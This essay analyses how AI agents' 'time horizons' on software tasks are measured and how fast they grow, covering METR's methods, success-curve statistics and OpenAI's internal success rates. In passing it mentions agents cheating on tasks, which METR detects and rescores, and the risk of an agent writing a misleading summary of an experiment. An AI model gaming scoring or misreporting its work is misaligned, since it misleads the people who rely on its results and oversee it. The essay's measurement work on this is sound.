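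Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same result, compared with about 60% if success depended only on the model and the task's length. They also estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty generally rose with the time humans need for a task, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent would therefore appear to have little more risk of failing a 30-minute task than a 2-minute one, though this may only reflect which tasks METR included.

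Researchers disagree about how much this spread in difficulty affects the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calculated the horizon both for a task of average difficulty for its length and for a randomly chosen task of that length. The horizon is shorter for the random task, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 21 minutes for the average task and less than one minute for the random one, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects much of the spread, since they fit it to all the tasks at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading models. The statistician suspected that Moss's model had treated errors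 in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

Repeated runs can distinguish the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task of length t as to succeed once at an equally demanding task of length 2t. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks. In the example above, an agent has a 64% chance of completing a random one-hour task, a 48% chance of completing it in both of two runs, and a 48% chance of completing a random two-hour task. The task length at which one success is as likely as two successes at length t would be more than 2t if the hazard fell within each task, and less than 2t if it rose.

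Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no significant evidence of a falling hazard for any model. GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed twice at one task length as to succeed once at 1.4 times that length, which points to a rising hazard. A shared technical fault could cause runs launched together to have the same outcome, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. The hazard still rose significantly for all five leading models in METR's older dataset and for three of five in the newer one.

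This result is much less secure than the proof. The result assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for long and short tasks, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. In the newer dataset, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. Tasks might also become harder for AI faster than they become longer for humans, which would look the same as a rising hazard. To settle the question, researchers would have to cut the same task off at several lengths and run each version many times. The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues came close to this for one artificial task, and the models became less accurate as the run went on.

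### Reliability of 99% and the cost of long tasks

The choice of curve matters most when work must be very reliable. The table below shows what three curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of six hours. The logistic curve's steepness is set so that it matches the Weibull curve at both 50% and 80% success.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1 hour 56 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 31 seconds |
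| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 54 minutes | 19 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Logistic | 54 minutes | 41 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The gap in the table is smaller, with the Weibull horizon a little under half the logistic one at 99% and between a fourth and a fifth of it at 99.9%. If the curves were matched on their slopes at the 50% point instead of on their 80% horizons, the gap at 99% would be nearly fivefold. With κ = 0.6 and the same 50% horizon, a twentyfold gap would require the logistic curve to have an 80% horizon about twice as long as the Weibull one. Such a gap would therefore partly reflect differences between the curves on moderately easy tasks, where there is some data, as well as the different shapes of the tails, so it is not suitable as a general conversion factor. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve as the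 more plausible in advance, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

METR does not report a 99% horizon for any model. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. Agents may also fail at a small rate regardless of task length. METR tried a success curve that never rises above 99.5%, partly because people fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. An agent with that limit would have no 99.9% horizon.

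The curves also imply different delays before agents can work reliably. With a constant hazard, the 50% horizon has to double about 6.1 times before the 99% horizon reaches the current length of the 50% horizon. With κ = 0.6, it has to double 10.2 times. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, these delays are 3.6 and 5.9 years. At the more recent pace of about 129 days that Metavert quotes, they are 2.2 and 3.6 years.

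On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, an agent that can retry after a failure needs fewer attempts on average to succeed if the hazard falls than if it stays constant. Suppose the same agent attempts a 60-hour task, and a person needs three hours to check each attempt. With a constant hazard, one success would take an average of 1,024 attempts and over 3,000 hours of checking, which would be impractical. The Weibull curve gives 16 attempts and 47 hours of checking. The logistic curve gives about 6 attempts and 19 hours, which might save most of the time a person would need to do the job.

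These estimates assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is unrealistic because some tasks are much harder than others. In the earlier example, an easy ten-hour task takes fewer than three attempts on average and a hard one about 22,000, although the agent's overall success rate of 18% suggests five or six. It therefore makes sense to give up on a task after the first several failures, which would still get roughly half of the tasks done at a modest cost. The other half would need a better agent, as would the third of tasks near GPT-5's horizon on which it failed every time.

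## Time horizons on software tasks

METR has estimated the 50% time horizon for models released since 2019, so it is one of the few measures of performance on long tasks that cover several generations of AI. It also depends less on the shape of the success curve than the 80% or 99% horizon does.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian give examples that range from looking up a fact online to writing a function or training a classifier. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST, a collection covering machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. The other sources are RE-Bench, which contains machine-learning research tasks, and a group of short software tasks.

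These tasks are less messy than most jobs. METR scores each one on sixteen features that make real work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2, with no task above 8.

To find out how long a task takes a person, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do it as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and computing environment as the agents. They may search the web, but may use AI assistants only on the RE-Bench tasks. About four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

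Because the contractors have never seen the project before, METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

To test an agent, METR first tries out harnesses on a small separate set of tasks and picks one that suits the model. It then does six independent runs of every task in the main suite, limiting the time and tokens for each run. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which the agent cheated, and it rescores those runs before the analysis.

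METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β measures how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The odds are even when the right side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by 0.55, which gives a success rate of 65% on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

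Large families of similar tasks could dominate the fit, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

METR calculates time horizons without using release dates and adds the dates only when it draws the graph, so nothing in the method forces the horizons to grow exponentially.

### Seven-month doublings and the faster trend since 2024

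In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best available model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fit their data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity at a finite date. They did not fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually flatten. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would have greatly changed the predicted plateau, and the good exponential fit is not evidence against one.

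Time Horizon 1.1 changed the tasks and the software that runs them. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring and openings for cheating.

| | Original suite (March 2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
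| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old results for the earliest models |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Part of the difference between these trends is real acceleration, since the doubling time since 2024 was already shorter on the old suite. But the change of tasks also steepened the trend. The estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower on the new suite than on the old one, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 55% and 11% higher. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one.

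The new software had less effect. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, and only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference, though GPT-4o and o3 did somewhat better overall with the old system. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The two suites also have 155 tasks in common, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Zhao found that the two public datasets share 1,707 runs.

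### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 the best agents were succeeding at many of the longest tasks in the suite. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or almost two years of progress at the 2019 to 2025 pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably.

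One would expect an interval this wide with so few hard tasks left. With a β of 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 44% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 24-hour horizon on 59%. If the suite had 31 tasks of that length and each were an independent all-or-nothing trial, chance alone would move the success rate by about nine percentage points in either direction. The long tasks would then barely distinguish an agent from one with twice its horizon. Repeating the runs helps little, because an agent usually gets the same result on the same task.

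METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the suite nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 17.4 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had reached an environment ceiling. If METR had plotted the share of tasks solved instead of a horizon, the curve would have begun to flatten as agents approached 100%, even if they were improving as fast as before.

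The rise in the 80% horizon also looked less dramatic than the rapid rise in the 50% horizon. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 essay about the faster trend, pointed out that on the 80% graph, Opus 4.6 was close to a straight line through earlier models. Its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer than GPT-5.2's. Some of the jump in the 50% horizon to 12 hours was therefore probably noise, though the 80% horizon is also a flawed measure.

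### The update of November 2026

METR replaced the saturated measurements on 20 November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take a person up to about 200 hours. The longest tasks in the previous suite took about 30 hours.

On the new tasks, horizons doubled every 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months), which is tenfold growth a year. A doubling time of 4.9 months would mean 5.5-fold growth a year, and one of 2.1 months would mean 52-fold growth. Even the slow end of the interval is faster than the 2019 to 2025 trend. But the interval includes both of the recent doubling times from Time Horizon 1.1, 131 days and 89 days, so the update does not show that growth sped up again in 2026.

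The newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, an article on the news site Paktechstan, attributes this figure to The Information and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but she raised it to more than 100 after seeing the result for Opus 4.6. Progress has so far been faster than her first forecast, but it is unclear whether it has matched the second.

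The new figures rest on weaker human data than the early ones. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Few professionals would repeat the same five-week project so that METR could average their times. METR's earlier comparisons suggest that expert guesses are commonly off by a factor of two or more, so a horizon of 40 hours could easily reflect tasks that actually take 20 or 80 hours.

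Kinniment and colleagues also found that agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones of the same length, so the time a task takes people evidently doesn't capture everything that makes it hard for an agent. A suite with a larger share of costly tasks would give the same agent a shorter horizon. The trend also applies only to work with a checkable result, since models still fell short of people on METR's new tests of judgement.

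Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that time horizons still make sense for tasks that take many weeks. She suspects that most projects lasting many months are really collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. In a month of software work, one person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the stock system, with both following a written plan for how the parts fit together. Several people couldn't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the exact state of the code and on everything tried before.

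If Cotra is right, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Some copies would manage and divide the work, and others would carry out the pieces. A modest improvement at that point would enormously increase what agents could finish. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because human teams rely on a shared understanding that their documents don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needed to understand the whole could itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a task would count as long only if more people could not speed it up.

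### How much a doubling is worth

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data. In their model, the gap between an AI's ability and a task's difficulty determines the odds of success. Difficulty rises with human time along a flexible curve shared by all AIs, but it can also vary between tasks of the same length and between task families.

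Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal multiples of time do not represent equal gains in ability. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases that cover the same distance on METR's graph.

To test whether the flexible curve was better, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their predictions beat their baseline, a version of METR's method, on all 12 measures. For most individual AI models, though, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The strongest models in the data were hardly affected.

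GPT-4's time horizon, about four minutes, falls in the range where difficulty barely changes with task length. In that range, a small change in measured performance shifts the horizon a lot, which may help explain why the estimates for the two GPT-4 models dropped so much when METR changed its tasks. Those models are also near the start of the trend since 2023, so an error in their horizons would change its slope even if every recent measurement were right.

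In the same analysis, Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores into minutes. The rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore be a good measure of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

Ability on this scale works like an Elo rating, with tasks in place of opponents. With a β of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies an agent's odds of success on any given task by 1.8, which corresponds to about 100 Elo points. A straight line on METR's graph therefore represents the same kind of steady gain as a straight line on a graph of Elo ratings in a closed game.

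Nobody knows whether the relation between task length and difficulty stays regular beyond the old 30-hour limit. Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason to expect it to, and difficulty could level off or rise steeply as tasks get longer. If Cotra is right that very long projects break up into shorter ones, a stretch where difficulty levels off seems likely. Horizons could then jump from one week to several months with little improvement in the agents. If difficulty rose steeply instead, horizons would grow more slowly even while the agents kept improving at the same rate.

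METR treats the human completion time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The analysis allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks whose length was only estimated.

The horizons are quite uncertain. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished, so averaging only the successful attempts underestimates how long tasks take. The largest effect came from assuming that METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another. This would move every horizon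 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic graph moves up without becoming steeper. The slope can change only if the percentage error varies with task length.

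ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible error of this kind. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better contractors, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the times for easier ones. If the recorded times were right for 4-minute tasks but half the true time for tasks recorded as 16 hours, the recorded lengths would span 7.9 doublings and the true lengths 8.9, so the true doubling time over that range would be 11% shorter than the measured one. The same error would matter more over a narrower range. If it arose entirely between two hours and 16 hours, agents would have made four doublings where METR counted three. Estimated task times make such errors more likely in the newest data, where the doubling time must also be calculated from a shorter period.

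### What growth over release dates says about returns

METR's results show that time horizons on well-specified software tasks grew from seconds in 2019 to about a week in 2026, and that the trend became steeper instead of levelling off. This rules out sharply diminishing returns over that period, but a trend over release dates does not show how much horizon developers gained for each unit of computation, money or research effort.

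Suppose horizons grow by a factor h each year while training computation grows by a factor g. If computation were the only cause of the growth in horizons, the horizon would be proportional to computation raised to the power ln(h)/ln(g). Doubling computation would then double the horizon if the power is 1, and less than double it if the power is lower.

*METR Time Horizons* cites Whitfill and colleagues' finding that computation and horizons both historically grew by three to four times a year. If horizons grow 3.3 times a year and computation 3.5 times, the horizon scales as computation to the power 0.95, so returns look roughly proportional. Since 2024, horizons have grown about tenfold a year, while according to the essay the cost of computation has grown no faster than before. The same calculation now gives a power of 1.8, as if doubling computation multiplied the horizon by 3.6.

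The result changes again if the input is effective computation, which also counts improvements in algorithms. The essay estimates that effective computation grows about tenfold a year. Recent returns would then be constant, and earlier ones diminishing, because horizons used to grow more slowly than effective computation. The same horizons can therefore suggest increasing, constant or diminishing returns, depending on what the researcher counts as the input.

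A change in training methods probably explains much of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates the acceleration to around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and finds it in several measures of capability besides METR's. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the boost from this training was temporary, because reinforcement learning at first used a small share of spending and companies could multiply it quickly without raising their total costs much. Once it takes up a large share, they can increase it only as fast as their whole budget grows. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027.

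The November update counts against the first half of that prediction, since its interval excludes doubling times as long as seven months. A trend that covers a longer period could still hide a slowdown in the last few months of 2026. The essay also mentions Ord's view that much of the recent growth came from letting models use more computation per attempt, which would be another way of spending money to get longer horizons.

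AI systems have become one of the causes of AI progress. After METR reported in November 2026 on the acceleration of research at Anthropic, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, described three steps by which better AI could speed up AI research: more capable models supply more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort unless experiments have to wait for computing power, and the effort produces more capable models. Davidson infers that the extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast, although the growth of computing power has not accelerated. He thinks a shortage of computing power could limit the gains later.

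He also thinks some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. If so, each unit of research effort now yields more, whereas if AI labour caused the acceleration, part of the slope of METR's graph reflects a larger research effort, and each unit may yield no more than before. Plotting horizons against release dates can't distinguish between these explanations.

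Davidson's first link is itself a return to capability. From a tentative reading of one report, he thinks a moderate rise on Epoch AI's capability index brought a big increase in the amount of useful research labour that models could supply. This would be expected if small gains in reliability make much longer pieces of work possible.

Researchers could measure how much computation alone improves performance, as Jones did for Hex, by training models of different sizes with the same method and giving each the same harness and budget per attempt. Public AI models differ in all these ways at once, and a comparable series of large agents would be extremely expensive.

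The acceleration may also apply to fewer kinds of work than the graph suggests. Epoch AI cautions that its evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has a clear target, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure itself works poorly in some fields. On video-understanding tasks, METR found that the time a person needed was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed, so a horizon in hours would mean little there.

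## Success rates in real research and engineering work

METR's main tasks have written instructions and a program that scores the result, and most real work lacks at least one of these. A researcher who asks an agent to speed up a test may not mention that the results must stay comparable with last month's, because any colleague would know. The agent also has to fit its changes into existing code, whose conventions may be undocumented. Feedback can be slow or missing. A flaw in a training run may take days to appear, and a badly chosen research question produces no error message. Only a person can judge some important qualities, such as whether an idea is worth pursuing.

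*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (METR, 2025) compared automatic scoring with human judgement of the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them. But when METR's researchers read the code as a maintainer would, they found none of it ready to add to the projects. Much of it worked but lacked tests of its own or fell short of the projects' standards for documentation, formatting and general quality.

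A person would have needed 26 minutes on average to fix the code that had passed, about a third of the time people had needed for such tasks. None of the results were usable without fixes, though some could have saved time. With only 18 tasks, the 38% could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI has measured how often agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them, using a method described in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI agent classified the outcomes of researchers' coding sessions, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an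 estimated four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), used an updated method and measured success without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

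Success rates also varied widely with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Monitoring may suit agents because the question is narrow and the run keeps producing new data. Many of the monitored runs may also have been healthy, so that the right answer was that nothing was wrong. Serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. The two kinds of work may also differ in length, so we can't tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

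These differences make the rise since March hard to interpret. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and serving tasks, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report mentions a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, but it measures this in tokens, which doesn't show how the number of tasks changed.

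Changes in delegation could also hide progress, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who requested at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but the tasks within a group can still become harder. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, and the published figures don't show whether this raised or lowered the trend.

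Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also bias the reported success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases probably include much of the work that is hardest to check, where agents may be weakest.

The November figures also exclude successes that needed an intervention. If more than half of the successes in a group needed one, the group's total success rate is more than twice its unassisted rate. An intervention does not always mean the agent made a mistake, since the researcher may have forgotten to mention a requirement or changed their mind. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could handle well-defined tasks of up to a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% unassisted success rate on tasks of four to eight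 hours only because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction.

Researchers evidently find the agents valuable despite the failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent in an OpenAI survey of 101 people would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

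### Work that only people can judge

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that test judgement in AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

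The designs had nevertheless improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The number of useful designs stayed at zero for the whole year. When work counts as a success only if it is good enough to use, a low success rate can therefore hide steady progress.

The models' weakness at scoring philosophical arguments may extend to other kinds of work. If so, an agent would gain less from revising a report, because it would sometimes choose the worse draft. This possibility is also a reason to be cautious about success rates that rely on an AI grader, though OpenAI reduced the problem by using only tasks for which it could establish what had happened.

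### Why checkable work is easier

Developers can use reinforcement learning only when something scores each attempt. A computer can run a test or check a proof millions of times at low cost, but it can't score a choice of research direction this way because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics to this difference.

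A check also helps an agent during the task. An agent that sees a test fail can change the code and run the test again. If it writes a misleading summary of an experiment, no test fails, and a colleague may be the first to notice the problem, after already acting on the summary. In one case of late feedback, OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics on 6 October and, according to The Rundown AI, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

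*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. It also quotes METR on why agents perform better on MirrorCode, a separate set of programming tasks, than on METR's main suite. METR suggests that MirrorCode's tasks have a precise specification that agents can check their work against, that AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

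The two explanations have different implications for real work. If agents benefit mainly from having a precise specification, a company could improve its results by writing better instructions and tests before delegating a task. Writing them could take up much of the time the agent saves, since working out what is wanted is often the hard part. If the advantage comes mainly from practice during training, agents would still struggle with a new kind of task, however carefully specified, until developers trained models on something similar.

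### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) estimates the difference by converting internal data from OpenAI and Google into 80% time horizons. He compares these with the horizons that benchmark scores would predict for the same models. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

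Naam also compares the internal data with the best model of 1 September, whose 80% horizon he estimates at 26.7 hours. This implies real 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, a 133-fold gap, and 9 minutes for Google, a 177-fold gap. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

His 12-minute figure for OpenAI is a reasonable reading of the data. The October results are roughly equivalent to 46% success at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours, where each time is the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve through these two points has a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, while a Weibull curve has an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes.

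The 26.7-hour figure is less convincing. Naam derived it from scores on Epoch AI's capability index, not from a METR measurement. On METR's newest tasks, the best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. For the six earlier models with both horizons published, the 50% horizon was 4 to 10 times as long as the 80% horizon. If that still holds, the best models have an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours, or roughly 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That range includes the ratio of 33 from Naam's comparison of the same models, but not his ratio of 133.

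The choice of capability index is unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap in predicted time horizons. Critics have called the index a poor basis for these predictions because it covers many abilities besides long tasks and the conversion magnifies small errors. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. If horizons grow tenfold over the same 14 points, each doubling corresponds to about 4 points, so a score that overstates a model's skill at long tasks by 4 points doubles its predicted horizon. A 33-fold gap would require an error of about 21 points, or a year and a half of progress. METR's direct measurements also lead to a similar ratio.

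Another objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it cannot access, or to pursue an idea that could never work. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have an 80% horizon of zero. Benchmarks have the same problem to some extent. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* points out that no model has a long horizon at 95% success on METR's tasks, because models struggle with some tasks, even quick ones.

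How much impossible tasks affect OpenAI's figures depends on how common they are. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 54% of the remaining two-to-four-hour tasks and 41% of the longer ones. The logistic curve would then give an 80% horizon of 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would give 77 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of two to five, a substantial part of the gap but far from all of it.

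Some critics suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in Naam's data. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That figure can't be converted into a success rate, because Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and counts Claude as leading when it does most of a task under human supervision.

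Anthropic seems unlikely to have a lead large enough to close a 33-fold gap, because Google's results are close to OpenAI's and METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as only borderline at designing tests. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

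How METR and OpenAI count human time may matter more than any of these objections. METR times contractors who have never seen the project. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the system, a two-hour task in its data might take one of METR's contractors 10 to 36 hours. That could account for most of the gap, but it would explain none of it if OpenAI's estimates also assume a newcomer.

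### Lower success or slower improvement

Naam claims that agents succeed less often in messy work than on benchmark tasks of the same length, and that they are also improving more slowly in messy work. These two claims need different evidence. If time horizons in real work were always a thirtieth as long as on benchmarks but doubled just as often, agents in real work would lag by about five doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling.

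There is strong evidence that agents succeed less often in real work, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The evidence includes METR's review of code that had passed its tests and OpenAI's own comparison. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* also found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of similar length. METR measured human time the same way for both, so this comparison avoids the problem of different units. OpenAI's figures may overstate success in research work generally, because researchers presumably withhold many tasks they expect an agent to fail.

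Whether improvement is slower depends on the measure. The horizons in this table come from logistic curves fitted to OpenAI's two groups of tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | Odds up 2.9-fold |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | Odds up 3.6-fold |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

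At their central rate, METR's benchmark horizons would grow nearly fourfold in seven months, or 2.7-fold at the slow end of the 95% interval. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew slightly less than 2.7-fold and its 80% horizon hardly grew, which fits Naam's claim. The change in the odds of success fits it less clearly. With the β of 0.6 used in earlier examples, METR's central rate would multiply an agent's odds on a given task by 3.2 in seven months. The odds rose by more than that in one of OpenAI's two groups of tasks and by less in the other.

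The 80% horizon is the least reliable row of the table. Both groups of tasks are much longer than 16 minutes, so estimating it requires extending a curve well beyond the data. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, more than double the March estimate. Worse performance on long tasks would have made the agents look more reliable on short ones. Impossible tasks also distort the growth rate. If they made up 15% of the total in both months, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would have nearly doubled, from 17 to 34 minutes.

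Other evidence also does little to support the claim that improvement is slower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that success rates rose about as quickly on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. METR also found that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, but are growing exponentially at a similar rate. These tasks were still scored automatically, so they can't show how fast judgement improves.

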